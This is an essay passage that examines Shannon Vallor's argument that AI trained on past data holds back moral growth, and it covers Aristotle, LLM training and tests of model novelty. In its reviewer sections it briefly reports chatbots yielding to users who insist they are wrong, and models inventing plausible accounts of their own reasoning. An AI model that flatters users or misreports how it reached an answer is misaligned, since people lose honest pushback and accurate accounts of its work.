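# Shannon Vallor's AI mirror: do systems trained on past data hold back moral growth?

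## Virtue, practice and machine learning: the background

The philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the term "AI mirror" for a machine-learning system trained on records of what people wrote, said, drew or decided, which reproduces the patterns in those records without understanding them. Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, argues that such systems reflect the past, and that people and societies that rely on them keep repeating old patterns of judgement at a time when they need new virtues. Her argument rests partly on an ancient account of how people acquire character and partly on a claim about how language models work.

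Vallor's plainest example is email, which she discusses in a *Nonprofit Quarterly* interview about AI's effect on character (Gordon and Vallor, 2024). Her email app will draft a reply to anything in her inbox. She can edit the draft, but it is tempting to glance at it, decide that it looks good and press Send. Someone who does that never asks whether the reply is an honest, caring or courageous way of speaking to this particular person. Vallor sees no problem with this for marketing mail and the like, but she worries that over time people lose the habit of choosing what sort of person to become, and end up with whatever habits the software has led them into.

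The draft in the example could be a good one. Suppose a colleague sends round a weak proposal, and the program writes a truthful, tactful reply that is better than the one its user would have written. The colleague is no worse off, and the user loses something only if writing such replies benefits the writer.

### How a person becomes honest

The classic argument that moral virtue comes from practice is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BCE). He holds that intellectual virtue grows mainly through teaching, while moral virtue comes from habit, and nature gives us only the capacity for it. Nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, but people can develop in different directions depending on what they repeatedly do. We acquire virtues by exercising them, just as people become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, whereas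 we have sight before we use it. Aristotle's examples are justice, temperance and courage. Vallor applies the idea to honesty, which people learn by regularly telling the truth, gaining a better sense of when and how to tell it as they do.

This process of acquiring a trait by acting, feeling and judging as the trait requires is called habituation. It can go wrong, since playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones. A person who answers every awkward message with a convenient excuse is also forming a habit. By the same reasoning, sending a few thousand unexamined replies is a kind of training, though it isn't obvious in what, and carelessness seems a better guess than dishonesty.

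Aristotle discusses truthfulness in Book IV, but he means something narrower than modern "honesty". His truthful person claims neither more nor less for himself than is so, and stands between the boaster and the mock-modest man. Keeping one's agreements belongs under justice. Aristotle adds that someone who is truthful when nothing is at stake will be even more truthful when something is. This is in slight tension with Vallor's exemption for unimportant mail. "Sorry, I only just saw this" is a small falsehood in a trivial message, and on Aristotle's view people show a love of truth for its own sake in such trivial cases. Vallor could reply that a marketing department is hardly a correspondent at all. Still, the line between mail that deserves care and mail that doesn't looks harder to draw than her example suggests.

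Aristotle's word for what practice produces is *hexis*. Calling it "habit" can mislead, because that suggests passive routine, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains *hexis* as an active condition, a state in which a person must hold himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a virtue with a habit like tea-drinking. A virtue goes deeper and shapes what a person notices, wants and feels. Somebody who reliably tells the truth, but only for fear of exposure, lacks the virtue of honesty. The honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong, though not always overriding, reason in itself, prefers honest friends, and doesn't find stories of successful swindles especially funny. Virtue comes in degrees. A person who owns up to a mistake only after a struggle shows what philosophers in this tradition call continence, which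 they rank somewhat below owning up easily.

Aristotle asks how people can become just by doing just acts, if anyone who does just acts is already just. He replies that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or "at the suggestion of another", without yet being a grammarian. A piece of craftsmanship is good if it has the right qualities, regardless of who made it or why, but an act is *justly done* only if the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. Aristotle gives little weight to the knowledge and nearly all of it to the other two conditions.

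The email draft is almost literally a suggestion from another. It may be faultless as a piece of writing, but sending it falls short as an act of honesty if the sender approved it because it looked fine. The passage also supports the other side, however, because learners usually begin at somebody's suggestion. A child who apologises because a parent told her to is not yet apologising as a considerate adult would, but Aristotle insists that nobody has a prospect of becoming good without doing such acts. So help with the wording doesn't by itself rule out practice. A sender who reads the draft, notices that it claims too much and changes it has exercised judgement, perhaps more than someone who writes a hasty reply unaided. Vallor is concerned with cases where nobody asks the question, and how often that happens is an empirical matter.

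Good habits of this sort would still not be enough, because telling the truth well takes more than a willingness to tell it. Aristotle describes virtue as a mean between too much and too little, which varies with the person and the occasion. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds is too little, the trainer shouldn't automatically order six, since six may be too little for Milo, a champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Similarly, no formula determines how much of the truth about a weak proposal to put in an email, or in what tone. The right answer is the one a person of practical wisdom would reach.

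Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. Aristotle uses diet to show why particulars matter. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He says the young can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because particulars become familiar only through experience. Good intentions don't make up for inexperience. The Stanford entry compares the wise adult with the well-meaning adolescent, who hurts people he hopes to help because he misjudges what would benefit them. A wise person doesn't, for instance, hide a painful truth from someone who needs to know it. Vallor's example is a small child's question that a parent must answer with care and without lying. Most parents don't know how to do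 this at first, but they get better by doing it, with support from family and community.

If this is right, people learn to say things well mainly by deciding what to say in everyday situations. Someone who judges an email program by its emails considers what gets said but overlooks this learning.

### Vallor's work and its other sources

Vallor took a doctorate in philosophy at Boston College and taught at Santa Clara University, in California, from 2003. The idea of a moral skill that people can lose comes from a paper of that period, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015). Sociologists had debated whether automation strips workers of their skills, and Vallor asked the same about moral skills, using weapons, new media and social robots as cases. Vallor deliberately gave a two-sided answer, that these technologies might erode moral skills or build them up.

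*Technology and the Virtues* (2016) sets out the larger theory. It argues for twelve "technomoral virtues", beginning with honesty, which Vallor describes as virtues adapted to life amid fast and unpredictable technological change. According to her profile at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, she was a visiting AI ethicist at Google from 2018 to 2020, the year she moved to Edinburgh. *The AI Mirror* (2024) focuses on systems trained on data about people, rather than technology in general, and adds the thesis that such systems are conservative by construction. Vallor's article *In a Mirror, Dimly* (*Journal of Media Ethics*, 2025) extends the worry to storytelling. She asks what people give up when they leave the slow and frustrating work of making sense of their own lives to machines.

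Reviewers have read the 2024 book as a continuation of the 2016 one. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror by Shannon Vallor*, argues that the book's warning that technology can constrain how people change themselves deserves attention even from readers who doubt that anyone urgently needs new virtues. A reader could also accept the urgent need for new virtues and reject the warning.

Aristotle is only one of the ancient sources. The 2016 book draws equally on Confucian and Buddhist ethics, and the reason is practical. Smartphones and social media act on people everywhere, Vallor says in a podcast conversation, Wallach and Vallor, while no ethical theory commands assent everywhere, and she doubts that one could. What she found instead was a layer of shared practice underneath the theories. The three traditions disagree about the good life, and the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews'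 *Technology and the Virtues* observes that their moral exemplars would find plenty to criticise in one another. But all three hold that people become good through sustained work on themselves, and Vallor identifies seven elements of that work in each:

- moral habituation
- understanding oneself through one's relationships
- reflective self-examination
- deliberate direction of one's own development
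- attention to what matters morally in a situation
- prudential judgement
- extending moral concern appropriately

Vallor also takes from the Confucian thinker Mengzi the idea that a good person will not avoid certain troubles. She uses this idea to argue against handing care and combat over to robots. An awkward email is a much smaller trouble, but arguably one of the same kind.

Vallor keeps the practices of the old ethics but thinks their content has to change. In the same podcast she objects that Aristotle looked down on crafts and services because they meet other people's needs, and that most inherited theories address the individual when the pressing problems are collective. She adds that the ancient virtues developed to protect ways of life that eight billion people cannot return to. The Notre Dame reviewer is sympathetic but questions how new this predicament is. Moving from farms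 to factories also upended families and communities, and in that sense human virtues "have always been 'technomoral'". The reviewer grants, however, that the pace of change has itself become a major feature of moral life.

### How developers make a language model

The program that drafts the email is, nowadays, usually a large language model, and making one takes two broad stages.

In the first, pretraining, developers collect text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* says large models use hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from sources such as books, websites and scientific papers. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. As Bouchard explains in *How LLMs Learn*, the model repeatedly predicts a hidden next token, and the training program measures the error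 and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text "I am sorry for the" is followed by "delay". If the model gave "delay" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9, and if it gave 0.5, the error is about 0.7. Each adjustment changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough adjustments, the function gives good estimates of what comes next in most kinds of writing.

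A model at this stage only continues text. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this by giving two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, the same prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The version with pretraining alone continues the text as if from the middle of a document, because nothing has marked the prompt as one side of a conversation.

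Post-training, the second stage, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers may train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. They may also use human feedback. In IBM's outline of this method, people compare the model's outputs and say which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and its scores guide further adjustment of the first. Some developers add written principles. For tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, developers can reward correct results automatically. The course notes *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 2 Modern LLM Training* point out that this allows training on a much larger scale because it needs no human raters. The notes also describe how post-training can encourage a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it more computation to spend on a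 hard problem.

Once the model is trained, the user's email program sends it the incoming message, usually with some instructions. The model computes a probability for every token that might begin the reply. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software departs from the most likely token. The process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed throughout.

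Suppose a draft reads "Thanks for sending the proposal. I". The model might give "really" a probability of 0.3, "have" 0.2 and "enjoyed" 0.1 (the figures are invented), and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. A few tokens later, the draft continues "I enjoyed reading it", which a polite colleague would be likely to write. The sentence is true only if the sender read the proposal and liked it, and the text the model received may not indicate either.

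## What Vallor means by calling AI a mirror

The draft includes "I enjoyed reading it" because many people have written something similar to a colleague. In Vallor's terms, the program has reflected other people's politeness, and the sender has not yet said anything. She matches the parts of a mirror, one by one, to the parts of a machine-learning system.

### Surface, light and image

In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh in October 2024, Vallor compares parts of an AI system to a mirror's surface, the light that falls on it, and the image it reflects. The learning algorithm corresponds to the polished and coated surface, because it determines how the model responds to data, just as the coating determines how the glass reflects light. The data correspond to the light, and the output, whether text, picture or voice, corresponds to the reflected image.

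Vallor adjusts the first pairing because light doesn't change an ordinary mirror, whereas training data change a model. She asks her audience to imagine glass that light polishes, so that it reflects better the more light it receives. When training ends, the polishing more or less stops, and a user's prompt is new light falling on the polished glass.

Light therefore plays two roles in the comparison, and this is where an AI mirror differs most from a bathroom mirror. A bathroom mirror shows whoever stands in front of it and keeps nothing. Someone who opens the email program sees mostly a reflection of other people's letters, arranged around the message that came in. The mirror of a space telescope, an image from the same lecture, fits this better because it collects light that set out in the early universe, so what the astronomer sees is real but old.

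Vallor writes that mirrors "also magnify, occlude, and distort" what they capture, so by her account a mirror image is not an exact copy. *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, an essay on the medical humanities site MedHum, quotes the passage from her book. AI does each of these things, and it can also reveal what people can't otherwise see, as mirrors ordinarily do. The lecture's examples are models that detect early signs of cancer or sepsis in medical data, or evidence of insider trading in emails and bank records. Such models also magnify faint patterns, which is helpful when the pattern is an early tumour but harmful when it is a stereotype. Distortion occurred when Google's AI search summaries once included the claim that nutritionists recommend eating a rock a day. Vallor is rather grateful for errors like this because they remind people that no one is thinking behind the AI's answers.

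Occlusion matters more for her argument. A mirror reflects only the light that reaches it, and as Gordon and Vallor discuss, most human intelligence never became digital data. The existing data overrepresent men, English speakers, the Global North and the wealthy. For example, a way of softening criticism that is common in a language with few digitised texts will hardly ever appear in an AI-drafted email, and the user has no way to notice that it is missing.

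Vallor adds that no mirror is neutral. Just as manufacturers choose a mirror's coating, developers choose what an algorithm will emphasize or play down. This makes the metaphor more accurate but also looser, because an image that a company can adjust is partly a record of past writing and partly a product of the company's present decisions.

### Which systems the metaphor covers

In *The AI Mirror*, a review of Vallor's book, Smith and Bakiner (2025) quote her remark that "all technologies are mirrors" because they extend human values into the things people build. A wheel or a printed book shows what somebody thought worth making. The metaphor must mean more than this to tell us anything about AI in particular.

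The term "AI mirror" covers only systems trained on human-made data. Language models are the central case. Story also lists algorithms that assist with parole and hiring or select what people see online, and Smith and Bakiner mention insurance and medical diagnosis. When an audience member at the lecture objected that mirrors are flat and visual while people have many senses, Vallor replied that a model that handles sound, text and images together is still a mirror, only a more complex one.

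Vallor excludes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, from the metaphor. She tells Gordon that if it is a mirror of anything, it is a mirror of protein structures, and what it shows doesn't look anything like us. She applies the metaphor to models of our own "speech, thought, and action".

The border is less clear than this suggests. The lecture counts a model that detects sepsis among the AI mirrors, but such a model may learn largely from data such as blood pressure and laboratory results, which, like proteins, are not speech or action. Vallor could answer that medical records also show what doctors thought worth measuring. Language models raise a similar question when developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on human habits. She can make her moral argument from the clear cases alone,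 such as programs that draft a person's emails or rank job applicants.

### Narcissus at the pool

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Narcissus is a beautiful youth who bends over a pool, falls in love with the boy he sees there, and wastes away because he cannot leave. Vallor draws two warnings from the story.

Vallor uses the mirror partly to describe how people mistake a reflection for someone else. In a 2024 interview with the magazine New Humanist, she compares people who fear AI as a rival mind to a kitten that attacks its own image. Her book discusses the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, explains that Vallor treats the case as a symptom of a wider confusion between fluency and understanding.

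Vallor's other warning is that depending on these mirrors for self-knowledge may leave us "unwilling to move forward and leave behind what the mirror shows", in a passage from the book quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*. This can happen even to people who know they are looking at a reflection. Ovid's Narcissus stays by the pool after he realises that the boy in the water is himself.

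Reviewers have also found a warning about vanity in the metaphor. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, agrees with Vallor that chatbots feed narcissism when they apologise and give way to a user who insists they are wrong, since other people put up more resistance. But he points out that a language model, unlike a hand mirror, reflects a whole society rather than one face, and so gives its users a chance to learn about the world outside their own heads. Vallor recognises this difference when she contrasts language models with Echo, the nymph in Narcissus's story who can only repeat the last words she hears. A language model, Vallor says, instead returns "a statistical variation on the collected, digitized words of untold millions".

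That contrast is weakening as developers personalise their products. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a Google Gemini feature that can draw on a user's entire search history, a Meta app that tailors its answers using activity on Facebook and Instagram, and email programs that imitate the user's own style. Such an email program gives its user a blend of what millions of people wrote and what she wrote last year. If Vallor is right about captivity, including her own writing probably makes it worse, because she has less reason to stop and change a reply that sounds like her.

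### Mirror, mind and parrot

Vallor proposes the mirror to replace the metaphor of AI as a mind. On the Edinburgh Futures Institute podcast *Futures Conversations*, she says the claim that AI is another kind of mind is plainly false, and also a terrible metaphor because it misinforms people about how the systems work. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a mind will expect that if it can solve a hard problem, it can also solve an easier version. In *New Humanist*, she gives a counterexample based on a puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river when certain pairs can't be left alone together. When researchers asked models the much simpler question of how to take one goat across in a boat, their answers involved a series of pointless trips back and forth, as one would expect from systems that return familiar patterns.

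Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a mistake that vanishes in a later version is weak evidence about what such systems are. Vallor doesn't rest her case on the mistakes, since she holds that models only mirror common patterns even when they answer correctly. But if silly and good answers both count as mirroring, the mistakes give the metaphor little support, and no answer could count against her claim.

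Fernandez defends the metaphor differently, arguing that it leads people to ask better questions. He traces this concern to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot in 1966 and later criticized the habit of treating computers as brains and brains as computers. People who think in those terms argue about whether machines can really think, while people who think of AI as a mirror are more likely to ask whether the reflection is biased and how looking at it so much affects them.

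"Stochastic parrot", the best-known metaphor among critics of language models, comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the idea as a system that stitches text together from statistical patterns without reference to meaning or commitment to truth. Because the system must always produce a likely continuation, even where the data are thin, it inevitably produces confident falsehoods. Vallor accepts most of this. She compares language models to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

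The parrot metaphor describes what the machine lacks. Vallor's argument is about the person who looks to AI to find out what sort of person to be, and the mirror metaphor includes that person. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) uses "loudspeaker" to describe how language models reproduce colonial viewpoints common in their training data, and criticises companies for presenting chatbots as servile, harmless helpers. The loudspeaker metaphor is good at showing whose views spread furthest, but it leaves out the listener's habits.

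The mirror metaphor also has limits. Mirrors don't act, whereas a language model connected to an email account can send a reply as well as write it. A mirror image also corresponds point by point to something in front of the glass, while a draft reply combines patterns from a vast number of texts into a letter that perhaps nobody has written before. Someone who thinks of the draft as a reflection will tend to assume that it contains nothing new, but the metaphor isn't evidence for that. Smith and Bakiner expect some readers to wonder whether the analogy fully supports Vallor's argument, since mirrors also have good associations, such as the one that Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, holds up to examine herself.

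### How much depends on AI not understanding

Vallor says in the lecture that a reflected flower needs no water, a reflected flame doesn't burn, and a reflection of a mind is not a mind. This argument is incomplete, because some things still work when reflected. A map seen in a mirror can guide a traveller who allows for the reversal. Her opponents dispute whether thinking is lost in a reflection, like a flame's heat, or can survive, like the information in a map. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind language models, has said that people understand language in much the same way as these models do.

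Vallor denies that anyone has built a machine mind, mainly because she believes thinking requires experience. Thinking without it, she tells the science magazine Nautilus, "is like water without the hydrogen". Her book adds that mental life depends on the whole body, including hormones and digestion. Her essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) calls an AI tool "dark inside". She does not object to machine minds in principle.

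She also argues that models don't reason, because a model asked how it reached a conclusion makes up a plausible story afterwards. This fairly describes explanations that users request after the model has answered. It fits less well with the intermediate steps that many models now write before answering, because the answer depends on those steps. They may still be an unreliable record of the model's computation.

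Vallor holds that AI cannot enter what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the shared activity of giving, asking for and weighing reasons. In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Hudson (2025) replies that for Sellars, taking part means justifying and being able to justify what one says, which sounds much like something language models can do. He also cites Weizenbaum's chatbot, ELIZA, whose therapist-like replies made people feel heard and understood. ELIZA is poor support, since people can feel understood by a program that understands nothing. The point about Sellars is harder to dismiss. Vallor would have to explain what a model's justifications lack when they are relevant, correct and hold up under further questions. She would presumably answer that the model lacks experience or has nothing at stake.

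Story objects that even if Vallor is right, people may not stay confused for long, because "we are rarely duped by our creations forever". When photography was new, people misjudged what a photograph proves. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, believed in the Cottingley photographs, which appeared to show fairies. People later learned what photographs can and can't establish. Story expects them to adjust to language models in the same way, without the radical rethinking that Vallor calls for.

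The precedent is encouraging, but unlike AI, a photograph can't reply, and no camera company made money from people's belief in fairies. Vallor claims that AI companies want their customers to mistake the reflection for a mind. She also meets a worse confusion, which familiarity with AI may not cure. She told Nautilus that after her talks, somebody often agrees that AI has no mind but adds that people don't really have one either, since they too just match patterns.

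Story's objection applies only to the first of the two warnings. The woman who sends a finished draft knows that a program wrote it. All her beliefs about AI could be correct, and she might still never ask whether the reply is honest.

So the moral argument depends less on the claim about minds than Vallor's rhetoric suggests. Someone whose difficult emails were all written for years by a wise friend who understood everything would get no more practice than someone who left them to an AI. In the lecture, Vallor compares AI to a robot that a catapult hurls to the top of a mountain. Someone who rides up on its back learns nothing about climbing, however clever the robot is. Vallor even says that an AI able to do all the work of a mind would be the worst case, which makes little sense if the trouble is that AI can't think.

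Even if AI lacks understanding, it doesn't follow that it must repeat the past. Natural selection has produced many new things without understanding anything. But the claim that AI lacks a mind does affect whether it could be a real partner in moral discussion, someone whose disagreement a person has to answer, rather than a source of useful sentences.

### The argument in five premises

The following is a reconstruction of Vallor's moral argument, which she makes mainly through images and examples. It leaves aside the question of minds. The fifth premise is also the conclusion.

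1. AI mirrors can only extend patterns from the past.
2. Moral growth, meaning improvement in the moral understanding, skill or character of a person or a society, requires going beyond those patterns.
3. People increasingly let AI judge and choose for them.
4. This takes away individuals' practice and narrows the values of the group.
5. So heavy reliance on AI holds back moral growth.

New Humanist has perhaps the bluntest wording of the first premise: "All an AI mirror can reflect is the past". The second rests on Vallor's view that humanity faces unprecedented crises and that existing ways of life are unsustainable. She asks whether anyone would climb a dangerous, unfamiliar mountain while looking into a mirror that points backwards. She draws on José Ortega y Gasset's idea of autofabrication, the human task of making oneself by choosing among open possibilities.

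Her case for the third premise covers two different situations. People give up a power when they rely on AI to decide for them, but institutions also take it from them, for instance when an employer lets an algorithm decide whom to hire. In the hiring example, the recruiter stops practising that power, while the rejected applicant hasn't relied on AI at all.

The fourth premise concerns both individuals and groups. Comment's *Seeing AI, Seeing Ourselves* takes Vallor's main fear to be that many people will miss their chances to develop moral and intellectual virtues. The lecture points out that colleagues who talk a problem over may decide that it is the wrong problem, or that the profitable solution is unethical. But in Vallor's view, an AI mirror won't question the task. Fernandez quotes the book's warning that backward-pointing mirrors become "straitjackets" on the moral and political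 imagination when people use them as windows into the future.

The first two premises prove little without this third one. Every book in a library also comes from the past, but few people think libraries stunt moral growth, since readers compare the books, argue with them and decide for themselves. The problem arises when something that contains only the past also makes the next choice. The loss of practice doesn't depend on the first premise, as the example of the wise friend shows. If AI turned out to be capable of moral originality, Vallor would lose one argument for her conclusion but keep the other.

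The premises also have a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, AI of this kind must hold back moral growth because of what it is. The book encourages this reading when it describes AI's algorithms as "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past" (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review). On the weak reading, AI as companies now build and sell it tends to hold back moral growth, but could have a different effect. The weak reading has at least as much support. Vallor tells Gordon that we reproduce old patterns with AI because we choose to, and that better design can do the reverse. In the lecture, she allows that AI tools could help to keep the space of reasons open, though most don't. The book also describes "a stark choice in building AI technologies" (quoted in Physics World's *Lost in the mirror*), and one option is to use them to strengthen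 our virtues.

These statements mostly concern different premises, so they are less inconsistent than they look. Vallor can hold both that the systems necessarily point backwards and that the harm to their users is avoidable, much as a rear-view mirror is dangerous only to a driver who steers by it. This reading fits her concession that developers could adapt a model to point out paths its user hadn't noticed, since she describes these as paths "that others have seen".

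The two readings require different evidence. A single AI system that went beyond the patterns in its data would refute the strong reading of the first premise. The weak reading could still be true however many such systems existed, as long as most people actually used tools like an email program that offers a finished draft ready to send.

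## Can a system trained on past data produce anything new?

Vallor argues that AI mirrors can only extend patterns from the past. Her evidence is mainly a puzzle that models got wrong, a question she put to a chatbot about unwritten stories, and a point about randomness. How strong this evidence is depends on what she would accept as new. An AI-drafted email is new in that nobody has sent those exact words before, but she clearly wants more than that.

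### Goats, boats and unwritten stories

When asked how to take a single goat across a river, models in 2024 answered with the pointless return trips from the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. In her lecture, Vallor generalises from such failures, saying that these systems can't think their way out of a paper bag unless a bag of that shape was in the training data. If she is right, models should keep failing easy problems that look like famous hard ones.

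*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) uses altered versions of familiar riddles, including one about a dog that crosses a river without using the bridge or wetting its fur. The traditional answer is that the river is frozen. The altered version is set on a hot day in heavy rain, and the model has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A model that still gives the traditional answer has overlooked the hot weather.

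The best current models still fail at easy questions, but seldom. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 questions that are easy for people, each in four versions with different names, wording or layout. The researchers kept a question only if at least one recent model had got it wrong. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly four times each. Four people who tried the original version of each question were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had thrown out every question that more than one of the four missed. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from questions about pictures, where a misread image is at least as likely a cause as a misleading memory.

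*GIM*, by Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) at Meta, includes a harder version of the river crossing among its 820 test problems. It has a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift to whoever holds it, so the textbook solution no longer works. Across the whole test, models that answered without first writing out any reasoning took the bottom places in the ranking. Gemma 4 31B lost about one unit of measured ability when it ran without its reasoning step, in a ranking that spans about three units. Answering straight away, as people also do when a question sounds familiar, may therefore explain much of the goat blunder.

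People make the same sort of mistake. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in short, everyday problems about cause and effect, which reversed the right answer. In one problem, the right answer was that the soup would get colder, and both people and models tended to miss it. People who got a problem wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it a second time, so their errors were not just lapses of attention. Being misled by a familiar pattern therefore can't prove that a system can only repeat the past, unless it proves the same about people.

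Researchers have also misread results from river-crossing puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-examines an earlier study in which models failed every crossing with more than five pairs of travellers. The boat held three people, and under the rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. The earlier study had counted the models' failures on these unsolvable puzzles as failures of reasoning.

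In her other test, which took ten minutes, Vallor asked the latest GPT model what kinds of stories have not yet been written. It listed what she regards as variations on existing themes. When she asked models about styles of art that don't exist yet, they suggested bio-sculpture, multi-sensory art and using technology to visualise emotional states, all of which artists have already tried.

The art answers are wrong, and they fit her account quite well. When asked what no one has done yet, a model that answers in one go tends to repeat what people usually say about the future of art. But it is hard to say what a good answer would look like, because anyone who describes a new kind of story in a sentence has to use familiar ideas. "A clever amateur explains a murder that has baffled the police" would have sounded like one more crime story in 1840, the year before Edgar Allan Poe published the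 first modern detective story. Vallor also didn't ask the other guests in the bar, most of whom would probably have done no better.

Vallor's description of human originality makes people and machines sound more alike than she intends. She tells Nautilus that people aren't locked into the patterns they have absorbed but "can rearrange them in new shapes", whereas machines recirculate the same patterns with slight variations. If rearranging old patterns is enough for human originality, the difference between people and machines may be one of degree, and a ten-minute test can't measure it.

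### What temperature changes

Vallor argues that raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, doesn't help it escape the past. She says the model only draws on "a wider spread of our historical data" and produces "a slightly wilder guess".

A small calculation shows how much of this is right. Suppose a draft has reached "I found your proposal" and the model has scored three possible next words at 2, 1 and 0. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and divides each of the three results by their total. At temperature 1, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the first word's probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665.

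| Next word | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful | 2 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| thorough | 1 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| baffling | 0 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Doubling the temperature makes "baffling" about twice as likely, but it doesn't add a fourth word or change the order of the three. A real model scores tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and temperature doesn't add to or reorder those either. Vallor is therefore right that temperature adds no information. It only flattens or sharpens the scores, which contain everything the model has learned.

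If the model writes a reply of 100 tokens, with the same three scores at every step, there are 3<sup>100</sup> possible replies, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. At temperature 1, even the most likely reply has a probability of only 0.665<sup>100</sup>, or about two in a billion billion. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most ten trillion passages of that length. Even if all of them were among the possible replies, the chance that the reply matched one of them would be at most about one in 50,000, and far smaller at temperature 2. Real models often give one token nearly all the probability, and they sometimes reproduce passages they have memorised. Still, a long reply made entirely of familiar pieces is nearly always a sequence that nobody has written before.

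This refutes a literal reading of "all an AI mirror can reflect is the past", but Vallor probably doesn't mean it literally. She says in the lecture that AI-generated essays and songs feel generic and familiar "even though we've never seen them before", so she knows that the sequences are new and means that the patterns are old. Her description of temperature is stronger than the conclusion she draws from it. A doctor's guess about a new patient also rests entirely on earlier patients, yet it can be the first correct diagnosis of a disease nobody suspected. Wild guesses are of little use by themselves, but they can be very useful if there is some way to recognise the good ones.

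Vallor also borrows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's description of AI's backward pull as a kind of time machine. She calls it perverse because it can't take anyone into the future and instead lets the patterns of the past leak into the present. This happens when people turn a prediction into a decision. Suppose a firm trains a model on its past appointments and hires the applicants who score highest. Next year's records will look like last year's, and a model trained on them will make similar predictions with even higher confidence. Part of Coeckelbergh's remedy, as Vallor quotes him, is to work out "how to let in the future" and make time for interpretation and judgement.

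Lee considers this argument about time the most original part of Vallor's book. The time machine is an objection to using predictions as decisions, so it would still apply even if models could produce something new. The firm would get the same result from a highly inventive system if it used the system only to rank people by their resemblance to existing staff.

### Four things "new" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which covers at least four things:

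- a new instance of a known pattern, such as a thank-you note in words nobody has used before
- a new combination of known patterns, such as a resignation letter in the form of a recipe
- a discovery that passes an outside test, such as a proof or a correct prediction of an unmeasured quantity
- a change in the standard, or in oneself, as when someone who has always sent polite falsehoods decides that they are no longer good enough

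Vallor readily accepts that AI can produce new instances and, to some extent, new combinations. According to *AI & relationships*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, she accepts in her book that a model can create in the limited sense of making something that wasn't there before. She contrasts this with expressing, which requires having something inside that needs to come out, and writes that AI models "have nothing to say".

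Vallor's example of the deepest kind of novelty comes from the musician Nick Cave, who has said that writing a good song involves an act of self-destruction, in which the songwriter goes beyond what he has been and done. Vallor thinks AI can break existing patterns to some degree, but lacks "the inner need to change oneself". In the lecture, she also gives a more everyday example from her childhood, when she was bored and had nobody to play with, so she decided to learn her mother's guitar. The guitar hadn't mattered to her before, but it came to matter because she chose it.

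Writing a song doesn't change a language model in ordinary use, because its parameters stay fixed while it writes. Training does change a model, but the developers decide what the training aims at. Still, a new standard may not have to come from somebody who has personally been through a change. A listener could hear a strange song by a machine that expresses nothing and come away with a different idea of what songs can be. The listener would then be the one who changed, which matters for Vallor's argument because she is worried about the growth of people rather than machines.

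Vallor's contrast between variation and expression leaves out discovery, though she admires an example of it. When an audience member asked about good uses of AI, she cited the protein model AlphaFold and said that without it, solving the same problem might have taken people decades or centuries. AlphaFold's developers trained it on protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured. Her argument about time, that predictions "can only extend the patterns found in the data", applies to AlphaFold just as much, even if, as Vallor can say, it mirrors proteins rather than people. Yet AlphaFold made discoveries by extending those patterns.

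### Rewarding what nobody has written

Pretraining makes a model better at predicting what people wrote. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model instead attempts a problem, a program tests the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

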